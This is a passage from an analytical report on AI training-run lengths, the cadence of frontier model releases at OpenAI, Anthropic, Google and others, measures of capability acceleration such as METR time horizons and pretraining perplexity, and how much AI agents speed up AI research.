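| 3x | Epoch AI, run-length estimate | 8.6 months |
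| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess | 4.6 months |
| 50x | Epoch AI, high end | 2.8 months |

According to the sceptical essay, Nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2's performance for $73, seven years after the original cost about $43,000. That 600-fold fall includes the effects of cheaper hardware, better data and better software, and it gives a g of 0.91 and a best run length of 13 months. The result is for a small model, but it suggests that the lowest rates in the table are too low for the total improvement a developer can expect.

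The rate of improvement may also be rising. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which leaves better methods and data as the likely sources. If these keep improving faster, the limit on run length will fall.

### Whether developers follow the rule

Developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. Many have trained on chips that were two or three years old, which a company timing its run to get the best hardware would be unlikely to do. New generations of chips arrive a year or more apart, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually means using the same chips. The calculation also counts the whole cost of the chips against one model, although a company can keep using them after the run.

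The rule is therefore a weak description of how companies decide, but it may still work as an upper limit. Sevilla and colleagues reply that laboratories start their runs at many different times, so in any quarter the laboratory whose run is closest to the best length will release the model with the most compute, even if nobody planned it. Some of the objections also favour shorter runs. If chips have other uses before and after a run, a developer gives up less by starting late. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, on the need to get the algorithm right before committing to a large run.

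Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait, unless they can add chips to a run in progress. Epoch AI believes they can, with some engineering effort, so it left rising budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate. That would be correct if hardware were the only other thing improving, because a developer could spend new money on the run as it arrived instead of waiting for it, and the best length would return to 3.5 years.

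But the added chips still train with the method chosen at the start, so a developer that will get most of its compute late gains by waiting for a better method. Sevilla and colleagues worked out the effect of adding chips during a run in May 2026. With their original growth rates, the best run lasts 6.5 months if the developer can't add chips and 10.2 months if it can. The same formula can take newer rates, with algorithms improving threefold a year, hardware improving 1.35-fold, and budgets tripling, which is about how fast OpenAI's compute spending is growing according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The best run then lasts 4.8 months without added chips and about 6.6 months with them, which is still below 8.6 months.

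A developer could avoid this limit only by also changing its methods during the run. It can't easily replace the design of a half-trained network, but it can change the remaining training data. If better data is the main source of progress, a long run loses less to newer rivals than the formula implies.

### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

The calculation assumes a single training run using one method. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning on pretrained models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone.

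OpenAI's measurements fit this account. In November 2026 the company published scores for how well its base models predict text. The commentator Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Changes in how the models split up text may have distorted the comparison.

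Such a project lasts well over a year from the start of pretraining to the last model built on the resulting base model, much longer than any run in Epoch AI's data. But the company can start each round of reinforcement learning with its newest techniques, so the 1/g rule applies to each round separately. The base model still becomes outdated, and at some point training a new one is worthwhile.

Developers also no longer have to finish a training run before releasing a model from it. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, the blogger sshh suggests that companies may post-train a partly trained base model and release it once it beats the finished previous generation. After quizzing models on dated events, sshh also estimates that every Claude Opus model from 4.7 onwards came from one pretraining run, with data ending in late December 2025. Further training can be very short. Axios' *Musk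 and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk promised Grok 4.7 within three to four weeks of Grok 4.6, after additional training on SpaceX data.

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because they had used so little compute on it. But according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

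### More chips and more runs

Epoch AI estimates that longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers can make up the difference only with more or better chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute used to train notable models. To sustain that rate, compute per day has to grow 2.9 times a year if training time grows 1.4 times a year, but the full 4.1 times if training time stays constant. The computing power of the chips that companies buy worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so growth of 4.1 times depends on the leading developers getting a larger share of the supply.

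A limit on the length of a run also does not restrict how many runs a company can start. If each run takes three months, a company with enough chips for three at once can finish one every month. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models of 2026 within about four months. Each extra run takes chips away from the others, so a company has to choose between training more models and training bigger ones.

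## How often AI companies release new models

A company can release new models more often if its training runs are shorter and it does several at once. By September 2026, a new flagship model was appearing about every six days across twelve companies, according to one count. This combined figure reveals little about any one company's pace, and other published figures for 2026 range from under four days to more than fifty.

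### Flagship releases since March 2023

A release counts as a flagship in the table below only if the company presented the model as its best general-purpose text model. Each model counts once, dated from the day ordinary customers could first use it, even as a preview. The table leaves out smaller models, models for a single field such as coding, updates that keep an old name, and releases to selected partners.

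Most of the recent dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and *Model Release Notes*, Anthropic's *Release notes*, and Google's notes for developers. Earlier dates come from launch announcements and, for several OpenAI models, from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run list of software releases.

| Half-year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | GPT-4 (Mar 14) | Claude (Mar 14) | PaLM 2 (May 10) |
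| 2023, second | GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | – |
| 2024, first | GPT-4o (May 13) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Feb 8), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Apr 9) |
| 2024, second | o1 (Sep 12) | – | – |
| 2025, first | o3 (Apr 16) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude Opus 4 (May 22) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25) |
| 2025, second | GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
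| 2026, first | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) |
| 2026, second | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Fable 5.2 (mid-November) | Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13) |

Some cases are debatable. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as its best model for chat, Anthropic presented Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) as the best for agents, coding and computer use, and Google described Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) in similar terms. The table omits all three because their makers called them the best only for certain kinds of work. The table also omits Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same prices as Argon and will replace it on December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

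These dates give the following average intervals, in days. Each interval belongs to the half-year in which it ended.

| Half-year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 237 | 126 | – |
| 2024, first | 189 | 106 | 168 |
| 2024, second | 122 | – | – |
| 2025, first | 216 | 168 | 175 |
| 2025, second | 80 | 93 | 238 |
| 2026, first | 67 | 49 | 93 |
| 2026, second (to December 5) | 69 | about 80 | 236 |

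OpenAI and Anthropic now release flagship models about twice as often as they did in 2024, but most of the change came in one step in mid-2025. OpenAI's last five intervals between releases, which cover eleven months, were 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days. That is close to a plateau, although a year is a short time to judge by. Anthropic's interval got shorter and then longer, and Google's shows no trend.

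Each average is based on at most four intervals, so one launch can change it a lot. Anthropic's 49-day average includes a 12-day gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the other three intervals average 62 days. Counting Gemini 3.5 Flash as a flagship would split Google's latest interval, 236 days, into intervals of 89 and 147 days.

Companies also don't fully control their release dates. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it and restored access on July 1. *Welcome to July 8, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went on general release only after the US Commerce Department had cleared it. Chen (2026) describes a month in which government and voluntary reviews held back the most capable models, followed by frontier releases from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta within about 48 hours. OpenAI's 77-day interval therefore includes some waiting unrelated to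 how fast it could build a model.

### Why published counts disagree

Several people have tried to measure the pace of releases across the industry. In *The Release Clock* (2026), the newsletter writer Anthony Segreto counted 67 flagship releases. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report from a search service, draws on a list of 223 models. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), reported an average of one new flagship every six days. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) covers only major versions. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) used the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

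| Count | Companies | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 7 | Flagships, including minor versions | One every 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026 |
| Keenable | 10 | All public frontier language models | One every 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024, 4.3 in 2025 and 3.9 from January to July 2026 |
| 新智元 | 2 | Flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic | One every 19 days in 2026, to September 22 |
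| 新智元 | 12 | The same, plus ten Chinese companies | One every 6 days in 2026, to September 22 |
| SwiftAlerts | 5 | New models and major versions | In the year to June 2026: Anthropic 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2, Meta 0 |
| Tunguz | "Major labs" | Models in the catalogue | About 20 a month, flat since November 2025 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as a release. SwiftAlerts lists 11 OpenAI models between early 2023 and mid-2026. Keenable's list, which goes back to 2018, has 63.

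The number of companies matters just as much. When one pools several companies, their release rates add up, so the industry's average gap is:

- industry gap = 1 ÷ (1/gap of company A + 1/gap of company B + ...)

Five companies that each release a model every 50 days together release one every 10 days on average. If five more companies start releasing at the same pace, the average time between releases falls to 5 days, though no company has sped up.

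The headline figure of six days is so short mostly because it pools releases from the twelve companies. Together they released 42 flagships in 265 days, or one every 6.3 days, while the average company took 76 days between flagships. Pooling also shortens the interval for the three companies in the table of flagships. In 2026 OpenAI averaged 68 days between flagships, Anthropic about 59 and Google 165, but the three together released one every 26 days.

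Segreto acknowledges that the industry-wide figures are largely a "composition effect" and also gives the intervals between releases for single companies. By his count, Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. The stricter table of flagships gives 106, 131 and 59 days for Anthropic and 156, 114 and 68 for OpenAI for the same years. It also shows that both companies have sped up since 2024, but it doesn't show their intervals halving every year.

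Extending his trends, Segreto projects that Anthropic will release a new model every day by about 2031 and OpenAI by about 2033. According to 新智元, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, expects the industry to reach one a day by early 2027. But Segreto also points out that part of the latest halving came from companies releasing improvements in smaller pieces instead of saving them for an annual flagship. That change can happen only once, so another halving would need a new cause.

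Tunguz's flat trend conflicts less with the other counts than it seems to, because his data begin in November 2025, after most of the speed-up. In Keenable's data, the number of releases grew by 162 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025, but the pace from January to July 2026 was only 12 percent above the 2025 pace.

Tunguz's count stops in August, and the flat stretch may have ended since. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a much broader tracker, lists 117 models for the first half of 2026 and 163 for July to October, with a peak of 59 in September. It includes very small models from minor developers, so the jump is better evidence of growth in the number of products on offer than of faster releases at the frontier.

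### How one model becomes many releases

Anthropic's average interval between flagship releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days between July and late September, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51, according to a Fast Company article (Sullivan, 2026). But the time between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company. Many of the other releases repackaged an existing flagship, often at a new price.

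Judging by the release dates, he appears to have calculated OpenAI's 51 days by averaging intervals of 77, 56 and 19 days. The last interval ends with the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's 26 days matches the 105 days from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 divided by four releases: Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Of these, only Fable 5.1 was better than everything Anthropic already sold. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price, and Opus 5.5 as matching Fable 5.1 on most work.

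OpenAI's apparent slowdown didn't last, either. It released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after Sullivan's count ended and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. With those two included, its average gap between releases in the second half was 42 days, down from 46 in the first half.

A company can get many products out of one pretrained model. It can train the model further, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o six times between August 2024 and April 2025 without changing the name. OpenAI wrote that the first of these updates was "not a new frontier-class model". A company can also let the same model work longer on each answer, as OpenAI did with o3-pro, a separate product with the same underlying model as o3. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o, as many as six of OpenAI's flagships in the table share one pretraining run.

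Companies also release smaller versions, which they can distil from the larger model, and versions for a single profession. These versions accumulate quickly, as in the GPT-6 family.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | New flagship |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Cheaper models for everyday work |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Close to Astra's ability at a fifth of its price |
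| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fast model for images, computer use and writing |
| October 30 | GPT-6 Rosalind | Biology research, for approved organisations |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | Security research |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | New flagship and a cheaper model |

Anyone counting every launch finds one every 12.5 days on average. Anyone counting flagships finds a single interval of 75 days.

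Google released flagship models about as often in 2026 as in 2024, an average of 165 days apart compared with 168, but it sped up releases of its smaller, cheaper Flash models. In the 236 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro and its successor, Google released four versions of Flash, and the gaps between them shrank from 63 days to 23 and then to 20. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after launching it.

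### Whether self-improvement explains the pace

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, proposed that the frequency of releases could show whether AI has begun to improve itself. He reasoned that if even very limited self-improvement is possible, the laboratories that have it should release both models and products more often (Mollick 2026). He thought this faster pace was already visible, but only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

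SwiftAlerts plotted the data the next day and found the pattern he described. Anthropic's yearly rate of releases had roughly tripled since 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. DeepSeek's was steady, and Google's had been flat until a burst in the spring of 2026. The article describes a modest kind of self-improvement, in which engineers use the current model to write the training and testing software for the next one. It also notes that more money, better management or a simple decision to release more often would have the same effect on release rates.

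The months since then provide a better test because AI's role in the work grew so fast. According to 新智元, Anthropic estimated that Claude could lead less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February, 12 percent in May and 26 percent in August. Sullivan reports that OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its human staff before June, but by mid-August they did 3.1 days of work for every human working day.

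OpenAI's average interval between flagship releases rose from 67 days to 69 in the second half of the year, and Anthropic's rose from 49 to about 80. If this work set the pace of releases, the intervals should have shortened.

Mollick's claim also covered products. Anthropic's notes on its apps list changes on 20 dates in the last five months of 2025 (4.0 a month), 25 in the first half of 2026 (4.2 a month), and 20 between July 1 and November 12 (4.5 a month). This measure is crude because an entry may announce a new app or a minor setting, but the increase is much smaller than the growth in Claude's share of the research.

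*Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), a February post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that OpenAI could easily manage four major updates a year, and that self-improvement would soon shorten the gap between them to a month. OpenAI has released five flagships in 2026, but most of the gaps have been longer than a month. GPT-5.4 arrived 28 days after the coding model that prompted the post, and the next four flagships followed at intervals of 49, 77, 56 and 75 days.

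The other half of Mollick's claim, that no other lab was speeding up, looks weaker now too. Google released Flash models more frequently over the summer. Meta, which had seemed to be dropping out, released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, together with its first paid access for developers, and Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both recorded no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, a gap that Segreto put at fifteen months. Segreto's list runs to July 16 but omits Muse Spark 1.1, which is a reason to check such counts against the companies' own announcements.

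None of this refutes self-improvement. Anthropic finished but didn't release three models between July and October, so its research may have sped up without making its releases more frequent. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. If those steps take as long as before, faster research leads to better models at the same intervals.

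### Money, staff, listings and marketing

Hiring is the weakest of the rival explanations for the speed-up. SwiftAlerts mentions two famous researchers who changed jobs in June 2026, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic, but they moved in the same week as Mollick's post, so their moves can't have caused a speed-up he had already noticed.

Funding better explains how often companies release models, since money buys chips and more chips allow several training runs at once. But Google and Meta are among the richest companies in the world, and neither kept releasing flagship models at a fast pace. Money may therefore be necessary for frequent releases but not sufficient.

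OpenAI and Anthropic hope to go public within the next year, which gives them a reason to release models often that Google and Meta lack. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Sullivan that before listing they must show that their billions in spending have built a business that can repeat its successes. Steady launches help to show this. OpenAI has another reason to want quick sales. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) cites a report that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster.

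A planned listing can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, had already gone public by July and kept releasing models. Grok 4.5 came out early that month, followed by Grok 4.6 and then Grok 4.7 on September 21.

Marketing gives every company, listed or not, a reason to release models often. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that laboratories time their releases to hold market share, win business customers or shape what investors expect. In CNBC's September 2026 report on the latest wave of launches, Ahmed Abbasi of the University of Notre Dame says developers compete for a share of customers' budgets and constantly remind customers that they innovate at least as fast as their rivals. Customers complain of fatigue but still switch models. On one service that gives developers access to many models, a model's use halves about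 every six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). At that rate, a company that waits six months between launches would spend most of that time selling a model that many customers had stopped using.

The clustering of release dates supports this explanation. In the first week of September, Anthropic released models on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on September 22. Four companies are unlikely to finish their research in the same three days, so some probably held a model back or hurried one out. OpenAI's shortest interval in the table is the 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company may have hurried GPT-5.2 out because Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days after GPT-5.1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the September releases differently,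 telling CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from summer holidays.

Outsiders watch the pace of releases closely enough that being slow hurts a company. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* remarked that OpenAI's pace had fallen behind its rivals', although the 56-day gap since its previous flagship was shorter than its average for the year. A company can answer that criticism by releasing a cheaper version of a model it already has.

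In 2026, companies launched more models but did not release flagships more often, as would be expected if they were marketing to customers or preparing for stock market listings. If AI were speeding up its own development, the interval between flagships would probably have shortened too. The listings may help to show whether the launches are aimed mainly at investors or customers. Launches of cheaper and specialised models should become less frequent after OpenAI and Anthropic have sold their shares if the main aim is to attract investors. If the aim is to win customers, the launches should continue for as long as people keep switching.

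## How fast capability advances and how long a lead lasts

Researchers estimate whether models are improving faster by giving successive models the same tests and fitting a curve to the scores. Release dates are a poor guide because a company can launch small improvements often or hold back a large one.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this approach to four measures of capability to test whether progress since 2023 was still linear or had accelerated.

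| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | One score per model, combined from many benchmarks | Strong |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Strong |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks, from competition problems upwards | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Programming problems with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

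A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an upward bend in METR's measure means the doubling time is shortening.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It tested each curve by fitting it to the early data, predicting the scores of the following six months, then adding one more result and repeating. The best predictor on the three accelerating measures was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason step by step before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

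A pair of lines, which describes a single step up to a faster but steady pace, predicted only slightly better than several steadily steepening curves. The study therefore can't settle whether progress sped up once, in 2024, or is still speeding up. It also can't isolate the cause, because reasoning models arrived in the same months as heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per answer. The three measures that accelerated lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML shows no speed-up, which may be because it tightly limits attempts and tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

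### Why frequent releases can look like faster progress

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a score. "Daily max" used the record as of that day, and "daily interpolated" drew a straight line between consecutive records.

To see why this choice matters, suppose a company's models improve by exactly 15 points a year and it releases each one as soon as it is ready. It releases a model about every 180 days in year one and every 30 days in year two.

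| Average score over the year | Year one | Year two | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual capability | 107.5 | 122.5 | 15.0 |
| Record carried forward | 103.8 | 121.9 | 18.1 |
| Straight line between releases | 107.5 | 122.5 | 15.0 |

If a company releases a model every 180 days, its newest public model is on average 90 days old and 3.7 points behind what the company can do. If it releases one every 30 days, the average gap is only 0.6 points. Carrying the record score forward between releases therefore makes progress appear about 20 percent faster when releases become more frequent, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Interpolating between releases avoids this error because the releases lie on the same straight line however many there are. Scoring every day, rather than counting each release equally, also keeps periods with many releases from dominating the curve.

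Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, so the rush of releases didn't create the acceleration. But interpolation can't correct for a change in the release lag. A company that starts releasing finished models three months sooner will appear to jump ahead, and holding models back has the opposite effect.

### The doubling time of time horizons

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

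METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on each task, having the model attempt every task several times, and fitting a curve to find the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the result measures task difficulty, not how long an AI works, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

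The earlier estimates below come from METR (2026), which recalculated the trend in January. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Old set of 170 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | Old set of 170 | 165 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023 | New set of 228 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | New set of 228 | 89 days | 17x |
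| November 2026 estimate | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | About 110 days | 10x |

If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 196 days, it reaches 98 hours after a year, or about two and a half working weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches roughly 270 hours in the same time, or nearly seven working weeks.

Horizons are clearly growing faster now than in the long-run trend. But November's figure for the doubling time lies between January's two estimates on the new tasks, so it isn't evidence that growth sped up further during 2026. The pace may have levelled off at a tenfold increase a year.

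The choice of tasks accounts for part of the change. When METR switched from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although most of the AI models were the same. The time horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

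Long tasks are the hardest to add. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no variation changed the doubling time by 10 percent or more. If METR overstated every human time by 50 percent, every horizon would be 50 percent too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for this.

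*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how easily one noisy result can mislead. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The November estimate of 27 hours, which was measured on different tasks, is only a little above her January forecast.

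Real work is also messier than any of these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimated how often agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, far below METR's 27 hours. But October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months.

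High reliability is much further off. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are also weak in judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

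### OpenAI's record of its pretraining

Another way to avoid tests that models outgrow is to measure how well they predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published this measure for the company's base models, using code from OpenAI's own codebase that had been kept out of training.

A model reads the code one token, or fragment of text, at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token), so a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, raising e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

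| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, but nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which score.

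Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old one. The fit is based on about a dozen models and a small amount of test text. Zvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it.

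Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI doing the work. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the scores as evidence that pre-training is still improving. Relying on a single measure can be misleading, though. The scores barely moved in the years before GPT-5.3, while capability kept rising through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

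A false plateau could also appear later, because no model can predict code perfectly. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. Progress on the chart would then appear to slow, even though each small gain might bring a larger increase in ability.

Pachocki wants developers to use the measure to pace their progress. They would agree not to exceed a certain score, combined with other measurements, until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Companies would first have to make their scores comparable, since they use different test data and split text differently. According to Lorica, Anthropic objected that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which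 has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much progress would still be possible under such a limit.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI describes its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026 as a measure of effort, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as research output. The figure does not necessarily mean that research increased fourfold, because agents can spend a day on a failed experiment or on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The cost of agents has also climbed, from a little over $600 of computing a day for the median OpenAI researcher in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October.

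According to Globaia, which charts data on AI, Anthropic divided model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, meaning that it took a high-level request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. It fully automated none of the work. The ratings came partly from Claude. Claude's ratings matched a staff member's exactly 59 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for two staff members rating the same task.

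Neither company's figure measures how much sooner a better model arrives. METR's study of Anthropic comes closer because it looked at the company's models. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since, a 1.9-fold speed-up (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

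Anthropic's staff perceived a far larger effect. Users of its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. Both figures could be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the work:

- overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work at the old speed + share sped up ÷ how much faster that share goes)

If half of the work goes 12 times faster and the other half stays the same, the whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would only double the overall speed, because the other half would still take as long as before. Further gains then depend on automating that half.

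People still make the main research decisions, and agents are much better at some tasks than at others. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Pachocki expects trust in monitoring to be a growing bottleneck, because a company that can't tell what its agents are doing has to check them or hold them back. Chips also limit how many experiments a company can run, no matter how quickly agents think of new ones. However, METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, compute or data over the coming 12 months.

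The 80 percent figure is the weakest part of this evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and when METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4-fold.

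As with Epoch AI's curves, it is unclear whether Anthropic's pace increased once or keeps increasing because each gain speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the present pace holds, and four or five years if it keeps increasing in this way.

### How long companies stay ahead

So far, no company has had the best public model for long. The highest ECI score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Globaia counts 12 changes of leader in that period, so the 13 leads lasted a little over 100 days on average. Some of these leads are uncertain, because the scores have margins of error and Epoch AI revises them as it adds models.

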